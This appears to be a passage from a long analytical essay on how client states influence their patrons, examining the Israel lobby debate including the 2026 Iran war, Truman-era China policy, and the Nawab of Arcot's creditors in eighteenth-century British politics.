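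They began with the scale of American support. Israel had received more direct aid than any other country every year since 1976. By 2006 it was getting about $3 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the American aid budget and about $500 for each Israeli. Israel received the whole sum at the start of the fiscal year, while other recipients waited for quarterly instalments, and it could spend about a quarter on its own arms industry. Since 1982 the United States had vetoed 33 Security Council resolutions critical of Israel, more than the vetoes of all the other members combined.

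Mearsheimer and Walt then considered what might justify this support. They accepted that Israel may have been a strategic asset during the Cold War. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Washington had to divert Patriot missile batteries to keep Israel out of the fighting, because Israeli participation would have broken up the coalition against Iraq. They saw a strong moral case for Israel's existence, but thought that its survival was not in danger and that many other democracies received far less. Finding that neither strategy nor morality could account for the support, they attributed it to the lobby.

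An argument by elimination is weaker if it leaves out plausible alternatives. American leaders may have mistakenly believed that Israel was valuable, which would have produced much of the same aid without any lobby. Voters may also like Israel. Quillette's *The Limits of 'The Israel Lobby'* (2024) maintains that Mearsheimer and Walt still do not understand American support for the country. Popular sympathy might explain some aid, but it hardly explains aid without conditions. In a May 2003 poll that Mearsheimer and Walt cited, more than 60% of Americans were willing to withhold aid if Israel resisted American pressure to settle its conflict with the Palestinians, and 73% wanted Washington to favour neither side.

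#### Why a committed few can outweigh an indifferent majority

Mearsheimer and Walt attribute this influence to ordinary interest-group politics. Politicians accommodate people who care about an issue when they expect everyone else not to hold it against them.

Suppose that 2% of a state's voters care so much about a foreign country that 40% of them would change their vote over it. Another 60% of voters mildly prefer the opposite policy, but only 1% of them would change their vote. A senator who sides with the majority loses 0.8% of the electorate, while one who sides with the small group loses 0.6%. The small group is therefore safer to please, although the majority outnumbers it thirty to one. This advantage is fragile, because if the share of the majority who would change their vote rose from 1% to 1.4%, the senator would lose more by defying the majority. A lobby of this kind does best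 on questions that most voters never think about, such as the terms of an aid package, and has a much harder time with a war that raises the price of petrol.

Donations can reward friends and punish critics, as in the race against Senator Pressler. Mearsheimer and Walt describe AIPAC steering money from pro-Israel groups for both purposes. AIPAC also helps congressional offices with their work. Douglas Bloomfield, a former AIPAC staff member, said that members of Congress and their staffs commonly turned to AIPAC for information before calling the Library of Congress, and often asked it to draft speeches, work on legislation and round up votes. Pro-Arab groups were weak or did not exist, so legislators who sided with AIPAC had little to fear from the other side.

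Intensity matters between governments too. A small state can put its best diplomats, and much of its leader's time, into one relationship, while the patron's officials divide their attention among dozens. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2017), an encyclopedia article, holds that small states can make up for their size with the right strategies. Concentrating on a few questions is an obvious one. The influence of weak states is also less paradoxical given that military power is of little help in deciding a subcommittee vote.

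#### The evidence

Mearsheimer and Walt's first example is Charles Percy, a Republican senator from Illinois who lost his seat in 1984. AIPAC's head at the time, Thomas Dine, said that Jews from all over America had gathered to oust him and that politicians "got the message". Percy lost narrowly, so AIPAC's efforts could have made the difference, but so could many other things. Dine also had an interest in claiming the credit, like the hired lobbyists who exaggerated their successes to the Nationalist Chinese embassy. Still, a reputation for defeating senators can influence other senators who believe it, even if AIPAC did not deserve it.

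A better test came in the spring of 2002. Israeli forces had retaken most of the Palestinian cities in the West Bank, and on 4 April President George W. Bush demanded that the prime minister, Ariel Sharon, begin to withdraw. Bush's national security adviser said this meant "now". Jewish leaders and Christian evangelicals pressed Bush to relent, and the Republican leaders Tom DeLay and Trent Lott visited the White House to warn him to back off. By 11 April Bush's spokesman was calling Sharon "a man of peace", and Bush later said that Sharon had responded satisfactorily, though Sharon had not withdrawn his forces. In May, over the administration's objections, the Senate passed a resolution supporting Israel by 94 to 2, and the House passed one by 352 to 21. Mearsheimer and Walt wrote that Sharon and the lobby "took on the president of the United States and triumphed".

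This case is stronger evidence of influence than most because Bush stated a clear wish and dropped it within weeks. But Mearsheimer and Walt themselves say that pro-Israel forces in the United States, not Sharon, played the key role. DeLay and the evangelicals had their own reasons for backing Israel and were central to Bush's political base. Israel benefited from their pressure, but that falls short of steering US policy. Presidents also prevailed over the same lobby in 1981, 1991 and 2015.

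The most contested claim in "The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy" is that pressure from Israel and the lobby was a "critical element", though not the only one, in the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The paper cites public appeals for war by Israeli leaders and the work of neoconservatives, advocates of using American power to remove hostile governments, several of whom held senior posts under Bush. Its own chronology weakens the claim, because neoconservatives had been calling for Saddam Hussein's removal since 1998 and could not persuade President Clinton or, at first, Bush to go to war. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed that, much as the Korean War had improved the China Lobby's prospects.

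Jacobin's *Reasons of Empire* (2026), a criticism from the left, asks why Mearsheimer and Walt did not react the same way to the 1991 Gulf War. It argues that destroying Iraq's army in 1991 served Israel better than the occupation after the 2003 invasion, which brought Iran's Iraqi allies into the new government. This suggests that a war's benefit to Israel is a poor guide to who caused it, though it does not prove that the lobby was unimportant in 2003.

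The definition of the lobby is another problem. Mearsheimer and Walt describe a loose coalition without central leadership, whose members want to move American policy in a pro-Israel direction. It includes Christian Zionists, who see Israel's rebirth as part of biblical prophecy, and excludes many American Jews. About 36% of American Jews surveyed in 2004 felt little or no emotional attachment to Israel. Yet Mearsheimer and Walt often write as if the lobby were one actor with a plan. Their definition also makes it hard to distinguish a neoconservative who wanted to overthrow Saddam for Israel's sake from one who wanted to do it for America's.

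Critics made a more serious charge, that Mearsheimer and Walt's essay repeated antisemitic stereotypes about dual loyalty and the power of Jewish money. Weintraub (2006), who was collecting replies within weeks of the essay's publication in *Some Rebuttals to Mearsheimer & Walt's "Israel Lobby"*, called it a "manifesto". Mearsheimer and Walt answered that the lobby was no conspiracy, that Americans were entitled to press for policies they believed good for both countries, and that they rejected the idea of dual loyalty "wholeheartedly". They noted that 52% of American Jews had supported the Iraq war, compared with 62% of the public at large, and said it would be wrong to blame the war on Jewish influence. In their view, accusations of antisemitism served to silence discussion.

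The charge is strongest where they treat someone's background as evidence. They list Jewish congressional staff among the sources of the lobby's power, and say that Aaron David Miller, one of Clinton's advisers, had lived in Israel and often visited. Neither fact shows that anyone changed a policy. Their account of what happened in April 2002 does not depend on such material, and readers can check it against the public record.

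### The war on Iran in 2026

The argument revived when the United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. *All the President's men*, by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in December 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked President Trump to approve an Israeli strike on Iran's missile sites. Two months later, the United States was Israel's full partner in a war to topple Iran's leaders.

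The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the weeks between, based on interviews with people who spoke anonymously. On 11 February Netanyahu sat opposite Trump in the White House Situation Room, where presidents rarely receive foreign leaders in person, with the director of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, on a screen behind him. Netanyahu and his team predicted that bombing would destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks and leave the government too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. They said street protests, with Mossad's help, might then bring the government down, and they showed a video of possible successors. Trump responded, "Sounds good to me."

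American intelligence analysts examined the pitch overnight. They judged that the United States could kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but that the promised uprising and regime change were detached from reality. The director of the CIA called the regime-change scenarios "farcical". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Trump that the Israelis habitually oversold their plans. Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem" and stayed interested in the rest. He thus heard from the American experts within a day, and the part of the plan they thought feasible survived.

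Trump also had his own motives. He had long regarded Iran as a uniquely dangerous enemy, Iran had plotted to kill him, and in January a commando raid had captured Venezuela's president without any American deaths. Several advisers said he had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting on 26 February. Netanyahu's clearest contribution was to the timing. In late February the Americans and Israelis discussed intelligence that Khamenei would soon meet other leaders above ground, and Netanyahu urged Trump to move fast.

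As in Keohane and Nye's asymmetry, Israel made a single presentation to a divided American team. Vice-President JD Vance thought war with Iran was a bad idea, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted it, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, preferred to keep up the pressure on Iran short of full-scale war. But Israel had little need to exploit these differences, because Trump decided and everyone else deferred to him. A prime minister persuading a president face to face is closer to ordinary diplomacy than to using leverage inside a patron's politics.

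Rubio suggested a different kind of pressure. On 2 March, according to ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026), he said the threat from Iran had been imminent because Washington knew that "there was going to be an Israeli action" and that Iran would then strike American forces. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) described the uproar this caused among Trump's "America First" supporters. The White House counsel had made a similar point to Trump on 26 February, saying that if Israel intended to go ahead regardless, the United States should too.

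If Rubio was right, Israel did not need lobbyists to have influence, because it could start a war that the United States could not stay out of. His explanation leaves out Trump's obvious option of telling Netanyahu not to attack. It was also convenient for an administration that had to explain why it had not waited for an Iranian attack.

The accusation against the lobby itself came from Joe Kent, who resigned as head of the National Counterterrorism Center on 17 March. Axios' *No imminent threat* (2026) prints his letter, in which he wrote that the war began "due to pressure from Israel and its powerful American lobby". He cited no meeting or document as evidence of this pressure. The planning group had excluded his superior, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, so he probably did not see the decision being made. He also blamed Israel for the Iraq war, and Democrats had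 opposed his appointment partly because he had embraced conspiracy theories.

Walt published a more careful version of the charge in *Foreign Policy* that same day, and Al Majalla's *The Israel lobby’s responsibility for the Iran war* reprints it. He puts responsibility first on Trump, then on Netanyahu, agrees that Israel did not "compel" the United States to fight, and warns against blaming American Jews. He argues that the lobby's share built up over years, as AIPAC and other groups worked to defeat the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, eventually persuaded Trump to abandon it in 2018, and made it nearly impossible for presidents to restrain Israel. Had Trump not abandoned the agreement, he says, there would have been much less to fight about.

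Walt also points to the people around Trump: the envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, whom he calls ardent supporters of Israel; Rubio, a major recipient of pro-Israel campaign money; and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a former consultant to Netanyahu's campaign. These ties are weak predictors of what people said in the deliberations. Rubio was ambivalent and Wiles was worried, while Hegseth, the keenest advocate of war in the cabinet, is not on Walt's list. The envoys fit his argument better, since they ran the talks with Iran and told Trump that a deal would take months at best, while an Omani minister and a British adviser who attended the last round thought agreement was well within reach.

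That last detail comes from two critics of Walt's position, Kurtzer and Miller (2026). In *The Problem With the Idea That Netanyahu Made Trump Attack Iran*, they call the idea "silly" and also pernicious, because it implies that Israel and Jews control American policy. Daniel Kurtzer is a former ambassador to Israel and Egypt, and Aaron David Miller is one of the people Mearsheimer and Walt had counted among Israel's friends in the Clinton administration. They write that Netanyahu pressed every president he dealt with for the overthrow of the Iranian government, and that all but Trump ignored or refused him. Saudi Arabia's crown prince was also privately pressing for an attack. They concede that Netanyahu may have determined the timing.

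Their comparison with earlier presidents is the strongest evidence in the dispute. If Netanyahu and the lobby had pressed the same case for decades, their pressure alone cannot explain why the United States went to war in 2026. The president had changed, and so had the situation, which the lobby had helped to create by 2018. Walt's account, which covers a longer period, therefore fits the comparison better than Kent's. Both accounts depend on how much persuading Trump needed to leave the 2015 agreement.

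Kurtzer and Miller also predicted that when Trump ended the war, Netanyahu would stand down. In June, after a pause in the fighting, Israel struck a petrochemical plant and other targets in Iran. Trump told Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026) that Israel had given him "very late notice" but that he had eventually got the strike limited. He could limit the operation once it was under way, but he did not prevent it, and it drew American forces back into defending Israel. They took no part in the attack but helped intercept the missiles that Iran fired in return. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu says Donald Trump controls Iran war* reported that in July Netanyahu denied having pressed Trump into the war and called him the "senior partner", though he would have had good reason to say so whether or not it was true.

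Observers disagree about how the Iran war has affected the Israel lobby. Mearsheimer (2026), in *Israel, Its Lobby, and the Iran War*, thinks the lobby shapes policy as strongly as ever but has lost control of the public discussion, now that so many people believe Israel dragged the United States into the war. Levy (2026), in *Is the Israel Lobby Doomed?*, thinks pro-Israel influence in American politics is weaker than ever, though not certain to disappear. Both could be right for a time, because a shift in public opinion threatens a committed minority only when enough of the majority start to vote on the issue.

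## The view that the patron's own interests decide

If a patron's own interests decide what its client gets, officials' private reasons for helping should be mostly strategic, and the help should stop when those reasons no longer apply, however hard the lobby pushes. Truman's policy toward Nationalist China is a good test, because the China Lobby pushed hard and the government's files from those years are open.

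### What Feaver found in the files

Historians writing before those files opened had to guess why Truman gave Chiang too little aid to win but never cut him off. Most blamed pressure at home. Some thought Chiang's friends had wrung aid out of a State Department full of Communist sympathizers, and others thought they had forced sensible officials to keep spending money on a lost cause.

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Truman Administration and China, 1945-1950*, Feaver (1980) set out to measure how much public opinion had influenced policy. He used newly released papers from the White House, the CIA, the National Security Council and the State, Treasury, War, Navy and Defense departments. He found that officials never seriously considered ending support for Chiang between the end of the Second World War and the start of the Korean War, and that their reasons had almost nothing to do with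 public opinion. He therefore broadened his subject to cover those reasons.

The China Aid Act of 1948 had been the best evidence for the older accounts. In November 1947 Chiang's supporters in Congress threatened to hold up emergency aid to Europe unless China also got aid. Secretary of State George Marshall suggested $300 million for China, and the administration requested nearly twice that the following February. Feaver accepts this sequence but thinks officials had already decided to give more aid and were only choosing their moment. They expected Chiang to lose eventually, but thought he would collapse quickly without American money, and they wanted him to last until the Marshall Plan had taken effect in Europe. They feared that a sudden Communist victory would weaken the French in Indochina and the British in Malaya, and make Europeans doubt that Washington stood by its friends.

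They also thought too much aid would be dangerous. They believed Stalin was content to wait and see what happened in China, and that a large American commitment might draw him in. Pressure from Congress could explain why Chiang got aid, but this reasoning also explains why he got so little. Philip Sprouse, a State Department specialist, wrote from China in the summer of 1947 that the United States would be right to withdraw completely if it were not for communism and the Soviet connection.

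Feaver concedes that officials hoped the aid would quiet Chiang's friends in Congress, whom he calls a "legislative nuisance". They may have mattered more than that, because one of the administration's strategic aims was to show anxious Europeans a united government. Feaver thinks Truman could have won a public argument by publicizing the corruption of Chiang's regime. But officials wanted to avoid that argument, partly because it would have made Washington look divided, so the lobby's ability to cause trouble was one of their strategic considerations.

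The lobby's failures in 1949 are stronger evidence for Feaver, because by then Chiang's friends wanted much more than the administration did. Claire Chennault, the founder of the Flying Tigers, proposed that American officers plan and supply Nationalist operations down to company level. General MacArthur told visiting congressmen that 500 fighter planes and some American volunteers could help turn the war around. The administration did neither. State Department officials objected that Asians would see the United States as another imperial power, that Britain and France would not help, and that the military budget was too small. Congress did vote $75 million that October, but the administration spent most of it in Southeast Asia.

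### The arms shipments of February 1949

Congress did change one decision slightly. In late January 1949 General David Barr, head of the American military mission in China, warned that arms meant for Chiang might soon fall into Communist hands. The National Security Council recommended suspending most shipments. According to memoranda in the Truman Library, Truman told his cabinet on Friday 4 February that he approved and would consult four congressional leaders about his plan. The leaders unanimously opposed any stoppage the next day, according to a note of the meeting in the same library, and suggested delaying shipments, if possible, without formal action. Truman took their advice on Monday.

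Feaver sees little difference between this advice and the Council's recommendation, which would have let selected shipments through. He slightly underrates the change, since Truman approved a suspension on Friday and had dropped it by Monday. But in a memorandum written that Monday, now in the Truman Library, Secretary of State Dean Acheson assumed only that ships already loading should sail, and asked how to slow down the rest. The leaders had changed the form of the policy and perhaps the cargoes of a few ships. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who was at the meeting, later took considerable credit for saving the aid, but as Sprouse remembered it, the State Department had itself recommended against ending it.

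### Would Truman have recognized Beijing?

Cohen's history of the lobby describes an administration preparing to recognize the Communist government in early 1950. Feaver thinks it never came close. In June 1949 the Communists let the American ambassador, John Leighton Stuart, know that he would be welcome in Beijing. Acheson forbade the trip on 1 July, the same day he promised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to consult Congress before recognizing a Communist government, as twenty-one senators had demanded. Feaver considers the timing a coincidence, but he grants that Acheson's department feared a public outcry, which might have lost it votes on aid to Korea and on the confirmation of a senior official.

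Feaver gives other reasons for the broader refusal to recognize Beijing. Officials feared that recognition would demoralize anti-Communists in Southeast Asia, and they were angry that the Communists had confined the staff of the American consulate in Mukden, in Manchuria, since late 1948. When the Communists put the staff on trial, Truman talked of blockading the Chinese coast and sinking ships that ignored his warnings. He did not need a lobby to make him hostile to the Communists. In August 1949, according to a State Department memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, he was already turning against an earlier policy on trade with Communist China. Under the same memorandum, officials were to explore aid to two other Nationalist leaders, which suggests that Truman cared more about resisting the Communists than about Chiang.

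Later historians have not settled the question. Nancy Bernkopf Tucker's *Patterns in the Dust* (1983) also used many newly available sources, but portrayed Acheson as a pragmatist who kept his options open until the Korean War closed them. Coyer's *Congress, China and the Cold War* (2013) names her and Thomas Christensen among the historians who think Congress significantly shaped China policy under Truman. Chang Tsan-kuo, who studied the press, thinks it did not. Imperial & Global Forum's *Losing China* (2022) summarizes the argument that better relations with the Communists might have been possible in late 1948 and early 1949 if Truman had kept his view of China as a kind of colony in check. On that account, the obstacle was Truman's own outlook, which did not serve the lobby or American interests particularly well.

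Some of the disagreement is about how to read ambiguous advice. In October 1949 three advisers told the State Department that it should decide now to recognize Beijing "in due course", once the new government met certain conditions. That advice could be read as preparing for recognition or as postponing it. Feaver's finding is also narrower than it first appears, because Truman could keep helping Chiang and still be willing to let Taiwan fall, which American intelligence expected to happen in 1950. The historian June Grasso, whose book Taiwan Review discusses, found evidence that officials had secretly diverted aid to Taiwan in 1948 and 1949. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, repeatedly advised against sending American forces to defend the island.

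### Why a president can ignore a client's friends

The American government was divided over Chiang, much as Keohane and Nye's asymmetry of coherence would predict, but he gained little from the division. Many officials in the Defense Department favoured more military help than the State Department did. In late December 1949 the Joint Chiefs proposed a modest programme of military aid for Taiwan, and days later Truman announced that he would send none.

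*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972) offers a general explanation for outcomes like this. Krasner was attacking a theory that foreign policy emerges from bargaining among government agencies, each defending its own budget and independence. Graham Allison had just applied it to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Krasner replied that the president has power over the other bargainers. He appoints and can dismiss the heads of the agencies, influences their budgets and decides which tasks they get. Above all, he largely decides who gets to speak to him. During the missile crisis, John F. Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, whose job as attorney general gave him no claim to take part. Kennedy also overruled his own committee of advisers when it decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site after the loss of an American spy plane.

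Officials do not always argue for what suits their departments. Krasner points out that in the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defence advocated diplomacy and the secretary of state defended the military.

Krasner's argument also applies to clients, though he was not writing about them. A client that wins over the air force has won over an adviser whom the president can overrule or stop consulting. In recollections Feaver cites, John Cabot, then consul general in Shanghai, said that the American ambassador to China, Stuart, had a Chinese secretary who knew everything he knew and reported it to Chiang. The State Department came to distrust the embassy's reports and asked Cabot to write to it privately. Even Netanyahu's meeting in the Situation Room in 2026 fits Krasner's argument, since he was there because Trump was willing to hear him.

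Krasner concedes that agencies can make policy when the president is not paying attention. This gives clients plenty of room, because much of what they want, such as rent for an airbase or delivery of spare parts, rarely gets a president's attention. Agencies also matter when time is short. In the first week of the missile crisis, the air force wrongly classified the Soviet missiles as mobile, which made a limited air strike look unreliable just as Kennedy was choosing a blockade. Krasner doubts that this decided the matter, but a client still has a better chance of getting what it wants if its friends prepare the president's options than if they only comment on them.

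### Israel as a useful ally

The argument that American interests explain US support for Israel has a realist version and a left-wing one. In the realist version, the United States backed Israel during the Cold War because Israel could defeat Egypt and Syria, which had Soviet weapons. Mearsheimer and Walt, themselves realists, mainly dispute this explanation for the years since the Cold War.

Left-wing writers such as the linguist Noam Chomsky and the political scientist Stephen Zunes also regard Israel as useful, but they define American interests differently. In their view, Israel helps Washington dominate a region that matters for its oil, which benefits officials and corporations more than ordinary Americans. Evidence that supporting Israel harms the American public therefore does little to weaken their argument. They think blaming the lobby understates American leaders' responsibility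 for policies those leaders would have pursued anyway.

The best evidence for this view is the timing of American aid to Israel. Israel had American supporters in the 1950s, but large-scale military aid came only after its victory in the 1967 war had shown how strong it was. In 1970 it prepared to intervene, at Washington's request, when Syrian tanks entered Jordan during King Hussein's war with Palestinian fighters, and aid rose steeply afterwards. But the 1967 war also made many American Jews more active on Israel's behalf. The lobby and Israel's strategic value therefore grew at the same time, so the timing does not show which of them caused the increase in aid.

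The end of the Cold War is a better test of whether the patron's interests or the client's lobbying decides policy. Israel lost its role as a counterweight to Soviet clients, but American aid continued on much the same scale. Defenders of the useful-ally argument can point to other services, such as intelligence, weapons testing and, later, pressure on Iran. Some of these are valuable, but if any service counts, the argument is almost impossible to disprove. Israel's usefulness also does little to explain why it received aid on better terms than other recipients. Truman's officials limited aid to Chiang according to what they thought it would achieve for the United States, and Washington has rarely been so strict with Israel.

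### Options that nobody proposes

Feaver's central finding is that officials did not seriously consider abandoning Chiang. They would also not have considered it if they had taken for granted that Congress would never let them. A lobby that helped create that assumption would have had great influence and left few signs of it. Bachrach and Baratz described this kind of power in 1962, and the possibility of it is the most serious objection to concluding from officials' papers that their own interests decided policy.

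Coyer makes a related argument about China policy from 1969 to 1980. Earlier studies of Nixon's opening to Beijing and the later establishment of diplomatic relations had concentrated on presidents and their advisers, who wrote little or nothing about Congress in their memoirs. Coyer grants that Congress had limited ability to direct policy, but argues that its most effective power was to define the "political space" within which presidents could act. Opinion in Congress had begun to shift in the mid-1960s, when hearings in both chambers changed the terms of the debate, and he contends that Nixon's opening would not have been possible without such changes. The limits on what presidents could do had already shifted by 1971, when the China Lobby lost its last big fight.

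Coyer also describes Nixon's White House misleading Congress about its concessions to Beijing, which is evidence that Nixon took the limits set by Congress seriously. But Congress may have set those limits without any influence from the client. Its members answered to voters and disliked communism themselves, so Coyer's argument would hold even if Chiang's government had never lobbied them. To credit the client, a historian would have to show that its supporters made the limits tighter than they would otherwise have been.

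Presidents sometimes say that domestic politics has limited their choices. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The China Threat*, a review of a later book by Tucker, reports that Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the domestic situation "compelled us to adopt an absolutely rigid policy" on China, including on trade. This is better evidence than silence because he said it in private to people who knew the alternatives. Recollections are less reliable. Clark Clifford, Kennedy's lawyer, remembered Eisenhower threatening to rally the public against Kennedy if he recognized Beijing, and thought the warning had worked, but Tucker is not convinced by the story.

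The absence of a recorded debate is much harder to interpret, as some invented numbers show. Suppose officials who wanted to keep supporting Chiang would leave no record of debating his abandonment in nine cases out of ten, while officials who wanted to drop him but thought Congress would never allow it would leave none in six. Finding no record then favours the first explanation by only 3 to 2. Long secret papers giving strategic reasons for the aid are more informative. If the first group would write them in eight cases out of ten and the second in three, the two findings together favour the first explanation by 4 to 1, provided they are independent of each other. A historian who began undecided would then be 80% confident in it. The detailed strategic papers Feaver uses therefore support his conclusion better than the missing debate does.

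Even those papers may understate domestic politics, which officials have reason to leave out of formal documents, though it does appear now and then. In January 1949 the State Department's Far Eastern office warned that abruptly cutting off economic aid would have considerable political disadvantages, "both domestic and international". The files of the 1950s are probably a worse guide than the ones Feaver used, because by then Service and other doubters had lost their posts, and those who remained had good reason to be careful about what they wrote.

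Comparing the United States with its allies provides evidence that American files cannot. Britain and France faced the same Soviet Union and had no China Lobby. Britain, which had Hong Kong and large investments in China to protect, recognized Beijing in January 1950. France was fighting Communists in Indochina, increasingly with American money, and waited until 1964. Each country's choice fits its interests fairly well, so American non-recognition in 1950 can be explained without a lobby. This is harder to argue for the next two decades, when Washington kept the policy even as its allies moved away from it.

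## The view that factions inside the patron use the client

Joseph McCarthy had shown little interest in China before 1950. He took up Chiang's defeat because he could use it against the Democrats, and Chiang's government benefited without having to hire him. People who think that factions use clients see this as the normal pattern, in which the initiative usually comes from inside the patron. A party, an agency or a group of investors wants to win a domestic fight, and it finds a foreign government that can supply something it lacks, such as money or a well-timed refusal.

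Contacts between a client and a faction inside its patron, such as an ambassador dining with a general, look much the same whichever side is directing the other. Timing should help to tell the two cases apart. A faction that is using a client will help it while the domestic fight lasts and lose interest afterwards, even if the client's needs have not changed.

### The Nawab of Arcot and his creditors

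Muhammad Ali Khan ruled the Carnatic, a region on India's south-eastern coast, from 1749 to 1795. The British called him the Nawab, or Nabob, of Arcot, after his capital. His patron was the East India Company, a London trading company with its own army, which had helped him win his throne and charged him for the troops that protected him. Around 1760 he began borrowing to meet these charges. Menon's *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis of the Eighteenth Century* describes how the Company's employees in Madras lent him the money as private individuals. He let them collect the taxes of whole districts as security.

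These loans split the Company. Its directors in London wanted peace and repayment of what the Nawab owed the Company itself. The lenders wanted him to have more territory, because the taxes he collected were their security. In 1769 the directors wrote that they were alarmed to think the Company had fought Mysore, the Nawab's powerful neighbour, so that he could pay his private debts out of Mysore's revenues. They dissolved the council that governed Madras and ordered an inquiry into the loans, but the creditors had enough influence among the Company's shareholders to get the order annulled.

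The lenders' greatest success was in the neighbouring kingdom of Tanjore, which the Nawab claimed. The Company's troops besieged its capital for him in 1771 and again in 1773, when they captured the raja, and the Nawab assigned the kingdom's revenues to his creditors. The directors ordered the raja's restoration in 1775, and Lord Pigot, the new governor of Madras, restored him in 1776. The restoration threatened Paul Benfield, the most notorious of the lenders, who had claims of £234,000 on Tanjore's revenues. Most of Pigot's council sided with the creditors, and several were creditors themselves. That August they arrested Pigot, and he died in custody the following year.

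The lenders probably never advanced much of the money. Menon doubts that the Nawab received even £100,000 in cash for the first large debt, which stood at £880,000 in 1767. Ten years later, three lenders promised him £160,000 to pay off his mutinous cavalry. They took two years to produce it and meanwhile collected taxes from districts he had assigned to them, so they were in effect lending him his own revenue. Interest ran from the start, and by 1784 this "cavalry loan" stood at £294,000, including about £134,000 for seven years of simple interest at 12%. The largest debt, about £2.4 million, also dated from 1777, and the lenders contracted it against the directors' express orders.

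#### The Nawab's friends in London

The Nawab also tried to influence British politics directly. In 1768, according to the University of Cambridge's *Macpherson family papers*, a young Scot named John Macpherson went to England on a secret mission for him. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in May 1806 the MP Whitshed Keene read the Commons an old committee report on the mission. According to the report, Macpherson offered the prime minister, the Duke of Grafton, a valuable present, which Grafton refused, and then offered the government a loan of £700,000 from the Nawab at 2% interest. A friend of Macpherson's replied that the report deserved no more credit than Robinson Crusoe. In 1776 or 1777 the Company dismissed Macpherson over his conduct on the mission, but it took him back in 1781, and by 1785 he was governing British India.

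His kinsman James Macpherson, famous for the poems he attributed to the ancient bard Ossian, became the Nawab's agent in 1778 and a member of Parliament in 1780. *Here continueth to lie* (Speranza, 2014) reprints his biography from the official History of Parliament, which says his seat in 1790 reportedly cost 4,000 guineas and records no speech by him in the House after that. He wrote to the prime minister and cultivated the Prince of Wales's circle instead. The creditors also held seats. Edmund Burke, the opposition's leading critic of the Company, said that Benfield had financed the election of eight members, including himself, in 1780.

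In 1784 William Pitt's government passed an act that put the Company under a Board of Control made up of ministers and required the directors to investigate the origin and justice of the Nawab's debts. *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the Motion Made for Papers* describes how the directors, who had never managed to trace the origin of the largest loan, drafted orders for an inquiry in Madras. According to Burke, the Board replaced the draft with an order to accept all the debts and pay them from the taxes of the Carnatic, and made the directors sign it. It also overruled their decision to return some territory to the raja of Tanjore, and awarded the Nawab about £400,000 in arrears of tribute from the raja. The creditors were to get £480,000 a year, which according to Menon was more than half of what the Carnatic actually yielded.

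On 28 February 1785 the opposition leader, Charles James Fox, asked the Commons for copies of the correspondence. Burke, closing the debate, argued that the Nawab and his creditors were "not adversaries, but collusive parties". He said the Nawab would not part with a shilling of his own hoard but eagerly signed over his territory and subjects. Burke said the cost fell on the public revenue, the Company's unpaid soldiers and the inhabitants of a ruined country. He attributed the government's generosity to a bargain with the creditors over the general election of 1784. The House rejected Fox's motion by a large majority.

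Burke was right that the ministers had dropped an inquiry that their own act required, but his explanation is harder to confirm. Pitt's majority after the election was so large that a few creditors' votes hardly mattered, though their money and boroughs could have been useful during the campaign. Burke was also less detached than he sounded, because his party had lost that election and his close friend and kinsman William Burke had been an agent of the Nawab's rival, the raja of Tanjore.

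#### Dupe or player?

Contemporaries disagreed about who was in charge. Burke wrote that the Nawab, unable to get the Company's army by asking for it, had taken advice to build a secret interest among its employees and among others "at home and abroad". The Madras government described him differently in a 1783 letter that Burke printed. By then it was fighting Benfield, and it complained that he had persuaded the Nawab to write to the Company in English, which the Nawab could not read. Benfield could then put whatever he liked in the letters and tell the Nawab whatever he liked about the replies.

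Wibulsilp (2019), in *Nawabi Karnatak*, makes a good case that the Nawab acted deliberately. He rented the Company's lands around Madras, often at a high price, and obstructed its attempts to survey them until 1779, apparently so that it would keep needing him. That year the Madras council leased him the rich district of Guntur for ten years. The directors and the governor-general in Bengal were furious and ordered the lease cancelled, but the council stalled until its acting governor lost his post. Investigators alleged that the previous governor, Thomas Rumbold, had taken 1.6 million pagodas (about £640,000) from the Nawab, but they could not prove it, partly because the Nawab would not help them.

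His behaviour as a borrower points the same way. When the Company tried to cut the interest on his debts to 10%, he feared that his creditors would abandon him, so he first added arrears at 20% to the principal. He was probably borrowing for his creditors' support as well as their money.

The influence the Nawab bought did not last. He died in 1795, and his son died in July 1801. The British said they had found letters showing that the family had plotted with Mysore, and the Company took over the Carnatic, leaving the family a small portion for its own needs. Debt was not the stated reason, but a state that had pledged its taxes for forty years was in no position to resist. Creditors then presented bonds for about £30 million, most of which commissioners found to be forged or fictitious. According to Hansard, the MP Philip Francis told the Commons in April 1806 that creditors had already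 received five or six million pounds. The following month Lord Castlereagh, a former president of the Board of Control, explained that the Company had become liable for the Nawab's debts when it acquired his revenues, and was setting aside £136,000 a year for the private creditors. Benfield lost his fortune and died poor in Paris in 1810.

### Stilwell, Chennault and Chiang

American officials competed over China in the Second World War much as the Company's servants had competed over the Carnatic, though more for control of policy than for money. Lin's *Reassessing Wartime U.S.-China Relations* argues that no one in Washington had clear authority over aid to China, and that T. V. Soong learned to go to another department when one refused his request. In November 1940 the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, hesitated to promise China money before consulting Congress. Soong went to the State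 Department, and by the end of the day its undersecretary had persuaded Morgenthau to announce the loan. The next spring Morgenthau wanted to release the dollars in small, supervised amounts, but Soong got the White House to endorse China's terms instead. Soong's influence worried George Marshall, the army chief of staff, enough that he set up a military mission in China that July, partly to regain control over what China asked for.

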